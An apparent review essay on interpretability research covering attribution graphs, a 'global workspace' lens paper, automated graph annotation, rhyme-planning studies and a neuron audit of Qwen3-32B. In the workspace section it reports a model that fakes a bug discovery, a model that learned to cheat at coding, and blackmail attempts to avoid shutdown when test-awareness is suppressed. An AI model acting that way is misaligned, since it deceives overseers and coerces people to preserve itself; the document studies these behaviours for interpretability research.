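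The scores also count a feature as explained whether or not anyone understands it. The team could check their labels for arithmetic features by charting how each Haiku feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as one for sums that end in 5. They suspected that labels for vaguer concepts, such as kinds of refusal, were worse. Most features in the case studies can't be checked this way.

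The paper shows 50 randomly sampled features from assorted layers of each model, including Haiku. This lets readers form their own impression, which the Sonnet showcase did not. The team didn't report how many of the 50 they could interpret. They calculated two automated interpretability scores, which improved as dictionaries grew and were better for cross-layer transcoders than for ordinary transcoders or raw neurons. They didn't include an untrained network in these comparisons, although Heap and colleagues had found that such scores were nearly as high for untrained networks as for trained ones.

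Anthropic did not measure how well it had grouped features into supernodes. Some grouping seems unavoidable. When the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a label like "say *during*" has to stand for several narrower features. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed, so they made groups by hand and left readers to judge whether these were sensible. Readers can inspect the members of each group, but they can't easily find out how many other groupings would have looked equally sensible and led to a different explanation.

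### Whether the real model behaves as the graph predicts

On 20 prompts, the team switched off every feature in each graph in turn, measured how much the later features changed, and compared the changes with the graph's predicted influence. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72. The graphs therefore ranked large and small effects mostly correctly, which is better evidence than a few successful interventions on chosen cases.

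The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It ignores the direction of each effect, so a feature that weakened another when the graph predicted the opposite would still count as a success. Agreement on direct effects is also close to automatic, as it was in the Haiku interventions, so only the knock-on effects test the graph's predictions, and the paper doesn't report a separate correlation for them.

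A more demanding experiment made the same change in the simplified model that the graph describes and in the real 18-layer model, also with frozen attention. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the responses' sizes, so nearly all of the mismatch at this stage was in direction.

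In later layers, the predicted and actual directions moved further apart, and the predicted sizes became badly wrong. Larger dictionaries predicted direction slightly less well and size clearly less well, although they scored better on reconstruction, completeness and automated interpretability. Choosing a dictionary by those scores could therefore give worse predictions of an intervention's effects.

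Ameisen and colleagues noticed that these results seem at odds with the successful interventions in the case studies. There, they usually changed a whole supernode at once, checked only whether other features and answers moved in the right direction, and tried a range of layers before using the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse. Picking the best layer inflates the reported size of an effect, which is a reason to distrust the smaller effects. It doesn't explain why replacing the Texas features with California ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento", so the strongest case studies still hold.

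### The July 2026 workspace paper

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a different method on newer models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic summarized in *A global workspace in language models*, dated 6 July 2026. They argue that Claude models keep a small set of concepts in a form that the models can put into words and reason with. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025.

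The method, called the Jacobian lens, needs no trained dictionary. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream alters the final layer, now and at later tokens, and average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. They then read the residual stream *h* at any token as

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where *W* is the model's own table for turning its final state into scores for words, norm rescales the result and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words (strictly, tokens) that the model is disposed to say. Nobody has to label anything, because each direction comes with its own word, and this removes one point at which a researcher's judgement could flatter the method.

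Many of the paper's claims do rest on rates, with the failures counted.

| Test | Sample | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the unstated step in a two-step question | 90 prompts | Answer changed to match in 61% | 28% when they swapped the rest of the concept's representation |
| Swap one concept under 16 kinds of question | 192 trials | 76 successes, or 101 at double strength | None |
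| Recover a known unstated concept | Six sets of prompts | Best on all six | Two older lens methods |
| Look for words about deception in a model that had learned to cheat at coding | 40 coding prompts | Strongly present | Almost none in a clean version |
| Remove words about being tested from a blackmail scenario | 6 prompts, 30 runs each | Blackmail in 13 of 180 runs | 0 of 180 without removal |

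In one example from the first test, the model has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model never writes "spider", but the lens shows the word in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In an earlier version with 50 prompts, the team picked replacement concepts at random within each category, and the swap worked in 70% of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

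Anthropic was unusually frank about its 192 trials. It took a swap that worked well for France and China, repeated it for months, animals and number words, and reported that at normal strength it failed more often than not. Countries did best and number words worst, and a swap was more likely to work if the original concept had appeared strongly in the lens beforehand. A user could therefore guess which swaps to trust, which isn't possible for attribution graphs that merely succeed a quarter of the time.

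The researchers wrote these prompts to contain one unstated step with a known name, so the rates do not describe everyday use. They also tested a broader sample of ordinary documents. When they removed the ten strongest lens words at each token across a band of layers, most next-token predictions changed little, but accuracy on the two-step questions fell sharply, to near zero in the most severe version. In a set of fourteen tasks, the model could still do simple classification but did worse at tasks such as translation and writing sonnets. These results don't depend on any one example, and they are good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses more for some tasks than others.

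The blackmail result is less robust. In the scenario, the model receives evidence of an affair by an executive who is about to shut it down. When the researchers removed the words about testing, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the situation was a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it sometimes attempted blackmail. They had chosen those words from the lens lists for the same six prompts, and the 180 runs repeat six versions of one story. The experiment shows that removing such words can expose behaviour that doesn't otherwise appear, but it is a poor guide to how often that would happen elsewhere.

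### Where the workspace paper still relies on examples

The readings of real audit transcripts are mostly individual examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 fails to find a bug in a program and decides to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. The lens shows "panic" at the comma where the model changes its plan, and "fake" before the model has written anything about deception. Gurnee and colleagues find telling words in all six such scenarios they present, but they don't say how many transcripts they looked through to get the six.

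The lens also gives researchers many words to search through. A transcript of 2,000 tokens, read at 25 layers with ten words each, contains 500,000 word slots. A researcher who already knows that the model cheated will probably find something incriminating among them, partly because the transcript is about cheating. To judge how strong "panic" is as evidence, one would need to know how often it appears in transcripts where nothing went wrong. The team had such a baseline for the model that had learned to cheat at coding. They fixed a list of words and the positions to read, then ran the same count on a clean version of the model. For the audits of commercial models, they mostly had only the transcript.

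Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who have long worked on workspace theory, questioned the team before publication. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the research was still changing in late May and early June, partly in response to their questions. Such outside questions offer some protection against testing only what the researchers expect to work.

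Gurnee and colleagues also admit that the lens sometimes produces word lists they can't make sense of. They write that readable lists are "the typical case" in their experience, at least in the layers where they locate the workspace, and that they haven't studied the exceptions systematically. Olah and colleagues also relied on experience when they made the same claim about neurons. The team could count the exceptions without much difficulty by drawing 200 positions at random from ordinary transcripts, mixing in lists taken from unrelated texts, and asking people who don't know which are which whether each list fits its passage.

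## Attribution graphs run in bulk on small open models

Anthropic left open how often people learn something from an attribution graph. Outsiders can't check this on Claude because its internals are private, but they can run the same kind of analysis on small open models. The open-source program circuit-tracer builds the graphs, and the website Neuronpedia hosts them along with the features. With these tools, some researchers have moved from a few chosen prompts to hundreds. Others have returned to the planned rhyme, one of Anthropic's best-known examples, to find out which models plan.

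### What a systematic test would need

A circuit is the components and connections in a model that do a particular job, and an attribution graph is one way to draw a circuit for a single prompt. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening on it. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open questions in statistics, reports that they have not agreed on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or valid beyond the cases studied. It cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of the field, on the lack of objective measures of quality.

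The statisticians propose a measure, like the R² of a regression, of the share of a behaviour that a circuit accounts for. They also want methods for testing many hypotheses at once. If a team screens 10,000 neurons with a test that wrongly passes 5% of irrelevant ones, about 500 will pass even if none matters.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard argue that a circuit is an estimate and should come with a measure of its stability. To find a circuit, researchers typically change one component at a time, see how much the model's answer changes, and keep the components with the largest effects. They found that a component's effect varies widely between inputs and that the usual search methods amplify this variation, so small changes to the data or settings produce very different circuits. The graph for the Dallas prompt could therefore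 be accurate for that prompt but not for similar ones.

Another problem is the faithfulness score that researchers use to choose between circuits. To compute it, they replace the signals from the rest of the model, for example with signals from another prompt, and check how close the output stays to the intact model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits of equal size, meaning the one that gives the intact model's answer more often on fresh prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods found for four language tasks, the worse circuit had the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

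The team also made circuits by randomly swapping parts of published ones, and kept all of them regardless of performance. On the same four tasks, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts. When the team used zeros instead, this happened in 53.4% of pairs on one task. Some of these errors hardly matter, since the average loss the team reports for some comparisons is 0.33 percentage points, or about one answer in 300. But in 333 pairs, choosing by the score lost at least five percentage points, even with signals from other prompts.

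Geng and colleagues want researchers to rethink how they find and evaluate circuits. Their own evaluation also relies on replaced signals, so a circuit that scores well on it may still differ from the mechanism the intact model uses. Ameisen's team at Anthropic had found a related problem, in which larger dictionaries scored better on completeness but predicted the effects of interventions less well.

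### Replacing the human annotator

All of these proposals require many circuits, but attribution graphs are slow to read. A researcher needs one to two hours to fully annotate one graph, and spends most of that time working out what the features mean and grouping them into supernodes. At that rate, annotating 1,000 graphs would take one person six months to a year of full-time work.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, handed the job to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. They studied Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, using transcoders that Google had already trained on each of its layers. Their pipeline has five steps:

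1. Build the graph with circuit-tracer and keep the most influential features.
2. Have GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts on which it is active and from the words it makes more or less likely.
3. Show GPT-5 mini the 50 most influential descriptions, along with the prompt and Gemma's likeliest answers, and have it propose named groups.
4. Present the remaining features in batches of 50, to join a group or stay out.
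5. Run a final pass that merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

This costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for a denser one of about 585. At 5 cents each, 1,000 small graphs cost about $50.

To check the quality of the groups, Patel and colleagues compared them with 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. The 15 prompts include "2 + 1 =", a question about Michael Jordan's sport in three languages, and analogies about currencies. They also had a language model write a description of each group, then used the description in two tests. In one, the model had to pick out the group's feature from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to pick the five texts, out of ten, that activated the group's features.

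| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The two versions of the pipeline did about as well as people on the texts and much better on the features. The feature test favors the pipeline, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading feature descriptions and the test measures whether a group matches descriptions of the same kind. People may also have grouped features by their position in the graph or their connections, which the pipeline ignores.

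The random groups are a useful control because they show that not every grouping scores high. But a coherent group can still be the wrong one for explaining the answer. On arithmetic prompts, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the calculation.

### The intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions

The team wrote 100 prompts of the same form as the question about Dallas, 50 with a US state as the unstated step and 50 with a country. For the capital of the country containing Munich, for example, the unstated step is Germany. The pipeline produced a supernode for the unstated step in 97 cases. The researchers read the other three graphs and found that two contained suitable features that the pipeline had failed to group, and one had none left after pruning.

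This is a real success rate, with the prompts written to a fixed template and the failures explained. The true rate for other questions of the same form is probably between about 91% and 99%. Anthropic's estimate that graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts measures something different, because Patel and colleagues knew which step to look for and chose a type of question whose circuit other researchers had already worked out.

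GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt, so it could have supplied "Germany" from its own knowledge of Munich. It was instructed to name supernodes using only the feature descriptions, but that may not have been enough. Interventions on the supernodes for the intermediate step are a better safeguard: suppressing them made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly. So the supernodes did affect the answers, regardless of their names.

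### A search through 1,000 graphs

The team then tried the pipeline on cases without a known answer. They took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, had Gemma predict the next word of each, and annotated all the graphs automatically. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, rated each graph on five kinds of interest. The researchers used these ratings to pick ten graphs to read themselves, and found two interesting.

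One prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the passage never mentions water, and when the researchers let Gemma keep writing, it described a fork of the Flathead River. They suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. The other prompt, about the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* winning an Academy Award, ended at "Best", and Gemma continued with "Animated". The graph had separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other categories, as if the model were considering several endings at once.

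Neither 2 in 1,000 nor 2 in 10 is the success rate for the full set of graphs. Nobody read 990 of them, so nobody knows how many of those were interesting. The ten that were read don't represent the rest, because they were chosen using GPT-5.4's ratings. Two out of ten is at best a rough measure of how often a graph that GPT-5.4 rated highly also interested the researchers.

Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would have fixed this. If readers had found five interesting graphs in a sample of 100, the 990 rejected graphs would probably have included about 50, and GPT-5.4's ratings would have caused the team to miss nearly all of them. If they had found none, the 990 could still have included up to about 30. At ten minutes a graph, the time Lindsey's team gave for an experienced reader, reading 100 would take about 17 hours.

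Even a perfect count would apply only to an unusual set of passages. The researchers kept a passage only if Gemma gave the true next word a probability of at most 80% and that word was not a common function word such as "the". They also dropped passages that ended on a word like "of" and took no more than five from any article. Only a few percent of the candidates passed these filters. The rules are sensible for finding graphs worth reading, but they exclude most of what a language model writes.

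The instructions to GPT-5.4 also limited what it was likely to find, because they illustrated the kinds of interesting result with examples from Anthropic's work on Haiku, including the hidden "Texas" step, the parallel routes in addition and the planning of candidate words. The fifth kind was open to anything else, but a search that starts from earlier examples will tend to find similar ones. Patel and colleagues fairly describe the search as a proof of concept and the graphs as a source of hypotheses.

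### Two other ways to group features

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026), Birardi and Paulo automatically grouped features by their behavior on four or five extra prompts about the same concepts, without relying on descriptions. A feature that is always strongest on the word "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group, while one that is strongest on words like "is" just before the name of a capital goes into a "say" group.

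They then tested the groups by swapping features, much as Lindsey's team had done with Haiku. To make Gemma-2-2B answer a question about one state with the capital of another, they weakened the first state's features and strengthened the second's. They repeated this for every pair of the 50 US states and, as a control, used random sets with the same number of features in each layer.

| Questions | Pairs | Swap worked | Random features |
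|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random control makes these numbers far more informative than a handful of successful swaps. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on the state capitals and applied it unchanged to the other three sets, so the low rate for painters suggests that a method tuned on one type of question may work less well on others.

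The rates are also inflated because a pair counted as a success if any version of the swap worked. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and searched for a better strength when the default failed. The default combination of all three was preferred in only 15% of the state pairs. Some versions strengthened the features for the target capital, so a successful swap doesn't always show that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

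Only one of the 50 graphs, the one for Dallas, had a human annotation. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states and the human groups did so for 38, a difference too small to favour either. Random features never succeeded, and features chosen only for their influence succeeded for at most 6 states.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed neurons instead of using transcoders, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They measured which words of the prompt drove each neuron and which answers it favoured, then grouped neurons with similar profiles. A language model described each group, and the researchers scored each description by how well a model could predict the group's behaviour from it.

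On eight groups from the state-capitals question, automatic descriptions predicted which words drove a group about as well as human ones did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). The automatic descriptions were better at predicting a group's effect on the answer (0.81 against 0.65). However, the team generated several automatic descriptions for each group and kept the best. They also chose by hand how many groups to divide the circuit into.

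All three teams tested their pipelines on questions asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city, the example Anthropic had already made familiar. The known answer makes the results easier to compare, but the field has so far measured its automatic tools mainly on a question it knows is easy to trace.

### Does planning in rhymes turn up elsewhere?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice of "rabbit" before it began the second line of a couplet is worth testing more widely, because it seemed to show that a model trained to predict the next word can plan for a later one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, August 2025) sets two conditions for calling a feature a plan. The feature must promote a word that comes later in the answer. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next word, change at least one word in between and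 stop the planned word from appearing.

Given the prompt about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model seems to have found the rhyme when it reached that word. One prompt is enough to show that a model can rhyme without planning, but not that Gemma-2-2B never plans a rhyme.

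The same team then took the first 60 tasks from a set of basic Python problems that the model could solve. The model appeared to plan in 13 and improvise in 11. The method gave no clear result for the other 36, for example because the later word was already in the prompt or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense. Planning therefore accounts for 54% of the classified tasks, but its share of all 60 could be anywhere from 22% to 82%, depending on the unclassified ones.

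These plans were also short. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python has the index 1. A feature for "1" influenced the model's choice of a comma eight tokens before the "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that the evidence from Haiku consisted of "a small number of persuasive examples" from a closed model that nobody else could check. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them both before and after training to follow instructions. They used 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

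The intervention subtracted a model's average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick" from its average at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", then added the difference at the end of a new line. This reliably changed the rhyme, and it also changed the words leading up to it. For example, Gemma2 9B's line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

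Maar and colleagues also removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model complete the rest. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the second lines had been leading up to it. They concluded that planning is a universal mechanism, though weaker in smaller models. But they chose the layer and position where each intervention worked best, which makes the reported effects larger than a fixed choice would.

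Whether this counts as planning depends partly on where the intervention works. In every model, Maar's team could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line. But a model that simply looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme would react the same way. The stronger evidence from Haiku was the "rabbit" features at the line break. Intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of the models Maar's team tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

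Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this distinction in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict the upcoming rhyme from a model's activations. In the largest models of all three families, the classifiers worked better at the line break than at later positions. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did. These two models evidently did not use the rhyme information at the line break, although it was present there.

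The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so the confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. But the result for Gemma-3-27B agrees with Maar's, even though the two teams used different prompts and interventions.

Emmanuel Ameisen, who led the *Circuit Tracing* paper at Anthropic, also co-wrote one of the follow-up studies. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examined five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It counted something as a plan only if it both caused a later word and shaped the words before it. In the simplest case, the model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently. When a model failed, strengthening its "accountant"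 features made "an" more likely, but strengthening random features didn't.

The longer plans that couplets require were much rarer. Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on 985 first lines. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

| Study | Models | Rhyme prompts | Planning found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 1 | No |
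| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 1,050 first lines | In all of them, but clearly at the line break in only two |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 985 first lines | Rhymes often identified early, lines seldom built around them |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion parameters | 5 pairs in the main tests | At the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |

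The follow-ups don't give a single figure for how often language models plan their rhymes, because they define planning differently. Every model plans under the loosest definition, but planning is uncommon among open models under the strictest, which is closest to what Anthropic described in Haiku. Someone who had read only the carrot example might well have expected every model to plan this way.

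### From small models to large ones

The follow-ups rule out a general claim that capable language models plan their rhymes the way Haiku did in the carrot example. They don't count against the Haiku finding itself, because it showed planning in one model, and a different model's failure to plan doesn't change that.

Rates do not seem to carry over well even between open models. Planning became more common with size among the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, but Llama-3.1-70B showed no sign of using a plan at the line break, although it is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The difference may come from the architecture or the training data, so size alone would be a poor basis for predicting how often a frontier model plans. A success rate for graphs of Gemma-2-2B would be an equally poor forecast for Claude.

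Mechanisms seem to transfer between models better than rates do. Researchers have found the two-step route from a city to its state and then to the capital in two Anthropic models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of components (cross-layer transcoders, single-layer transcoders and neurons). This is good evidence that the Dallas graph was not a quirk of one model or one dictionary. But the evidence covers a simple kind of factual question, and researchers have looked for this route much harder than for most others.

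The tools may do worse on larger models. Anthropic's dictionary for Haiku was less accurate and had more active features per token than the one for its smaller research model. An automatic annotator would therefore have to interpret more features and work from less complete graphs, so its results on Gemma-2-2B are probably closer to a best case than to an average.

Training time and expense also limit these studies. According to Maar's team, training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model takes days on an expensive processor, which is one reason both that team and Ma and Rui used simpler interventions. Neurons are already part of the model and need no such training, and Arora and colleagues were able to repeat their analyses on Qwen3 32B, about 16 times the size of Gemma-2-2B.

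## The Goodfire audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B

Anthropic and OpenAI trained dictionaries of features because they believed that single neurons are too tangled to interpret. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rested on misread examples. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job.

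This claim is about frequency among ordinary neurons rather than the best-looking ones. It drew a lot of attention, partly because commentators compared it with a figure of about 2% from 2023. The two percentages measure different things, and Cammarata calls the new one preliminary.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, and some of their money will fund the next version of its product. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the audit, which they can do because anyone can download Qwen3-32B.

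### Two famous examples, read again

In 2020 Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* with Olah, which presented a neuron in InceptionV1 as responding to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

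The new reading is plausible, although *Zoom In* also listed cat legs, which are harder to see as V-shaped. But people can find a common theme in almost anything once they look for one. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic but hedged response to Cammarata, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Ball means that a seemingly random mix may be coherent within the model, but his example also shows how easily a clever reader can find a theme where there is none. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns in 82% of random directions.

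In a fair test, a researcher would decide on the proposed meaning first and then check it against new pictures, including some chosen to make it fail. The dobermann and the snail would count as such a test if Cammarata had settled on the V shape before he looked at them.

His second correction concerns the standard illustration of superposition, a circuit in which a car detector seems to spread its signal over neurons for dogs. Cammarata writes that nothing later in the network recovers the car signal from those neurons. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that he knows of no other published example. If he is right, one hand-picked circuit helped persuade the field that neurons were the wrong thing to study, which shows that such examples can support pessimistic conclusions as well as optimistic ones.

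Cammarata's experiments on InceptionV1 are better evidence than either rereading. When he and Olah first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, one would expect the small networks to pack unrelated things together instead.

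Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still look mixed. In this process, a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection is clear to someone who watched the neuron develop, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would see two unrelated meanings. Whether to count this as one function or two is a matter of choice.

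### Neuron poles

In older language models such as GPT-2, a neuron's activation can fall only slightly below zero. Qwen3 and most other recent models calculate it as a product:

activation = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers from the residual stream, and *g* and *u* are the neuron's two learned directions. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor therefore works as a gate, and the second decides the sign. If *g* · *x* is 3 and *u* · *x* is −4, the gate is open and the activation is about −11.

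Such a neuron can be strongly active in either the positive or the negative direction, and different text may activate it in each. A pole is evidently one of these two directions.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a model's neurons look more specialized than they are. If a neuron is strongly positive on legal contracts and strongly negative on football reports, it has two unrelated roles, but each pole has only one, so the count records two successes. If 90% of poles have one main role and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main role at each pole, and some of those have a different role at each.

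### How firm is the 90%?

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He doesn't report the sample size, how the neurons were chosen, who or what judged them, or a score for random directions as a comparison.

In a footnote, he explains that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as "one thing". The Trump neuron, for example, responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons in the sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these sets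 as "relatively small samples".

Critics had the same dispute with Anthropic over the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose label fitted its strongest activations much better than the rest. Weak activations may have little effect on what the model does, and Goodfire later tested this, but a high percentage still depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

Cammarata writes that he doesn't think a single score is very important and that he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. He treats the score as an indication of a network's general condition and is more interested in why certain things share a neuron. That is reasonable in an exploratory essay, but readers took the number as a measurement.

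A random control matters more here than the exact sample size. If the same reviewers, with the same tolerance for related offshoots, found one main function in 85% of random directions in Qwen3-32B's activations, the 90% for neuron poles would mean very little.

### Where the 2% came from

Cammarata started OpenAI's project to interpret neurons automatically, which led to *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). The project scored neurons by simulation, in which a language model estimates a neuron's activity on each token from a written description. By what Cammarata calls the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons were interpretable, or roughly 5,200.

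The 2023 test required a description to predict a neuron's activity, whereas the audit of Qwen3-32B measured how many jobs a neuron pole has. A neuron with a single job would fail the 2023 test if the language model described it badly, so the 1.7% result reflected the tool as much as GPT-2 XL. The closest to a fair comparison is Cammarata's new count on GPT-2 XL, reported by Hindustan Times.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, recount | Cammarata, 2026 audit |
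|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What is counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counts as success | A description that predicts activity | One main meaning | One main job |
| Sample | 307,200 neurons | 500 at random | Preliminary audits |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Because GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, the entire increase from 1.7% to 70% on that model must come from better tools and a different standard of success, in unknown proportions. The 70% is the most reliable of Cammarata's figures for language models because it comes from a random sample of known size. The true share by his standard is probably between 66% and 74%.

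The further rise from 70% to 90% might reflect cleaner neurons in newer and larger models, as Cammarata believes, or the switch from neurons to poles. He also cites *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 because the human rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Weak automatic tools therefore can't explain that score, but a one-layer network may have messier neurons than a large one.

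### A fuller test, on another model

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), with Cammarata as a co-author. It studied a different model from the one in the audit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its neurons on any given token. The results test several of the essay's claims but don't document the 90%.

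Goodfire's researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of the model, which raised its prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of what neurons contribute therefore comes from their strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's decision to judge neurons mainly by those. A 2.9% rise may still mean a real loss of ability, as Gao and colleagues had warned about such figures for GPT-4's dictionary.

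Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activity into "modes", according to which other neurons drive it and which ones use its output. They report that the majority of neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. "The majority" is a weaker claim than "roughly 90%". A mode is also a computational role, so texts on quite different subjects can belong to the same one.

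For the last step, research agents (language models that can run experiments) wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time against random text.
- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, made up for 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
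- Agents used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least informative of these results because it comes from random text, which EleutherAI had warned is a weak test of precision. The simulation is harder to pass because the description has to stand in for the neuron inside the working model. Writing text that beats 10 billion tokens is also demanding, because a vague description would be unlikely to lead to such text.

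The paper's analysis of what neurons compute includes random-direction baselines. Goodfire has also published an atlas of neurons, so outsiders can draw neurons at random and check their descriptions, which they could not do for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Neurons in circuits

Arora and Wu, whose ADAG pipeline grouped neurons automatically, had already made a separate case for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they and their colleagues asked whether a circuit made of neurons needs more parts than one made of sparse-autoencoder features.

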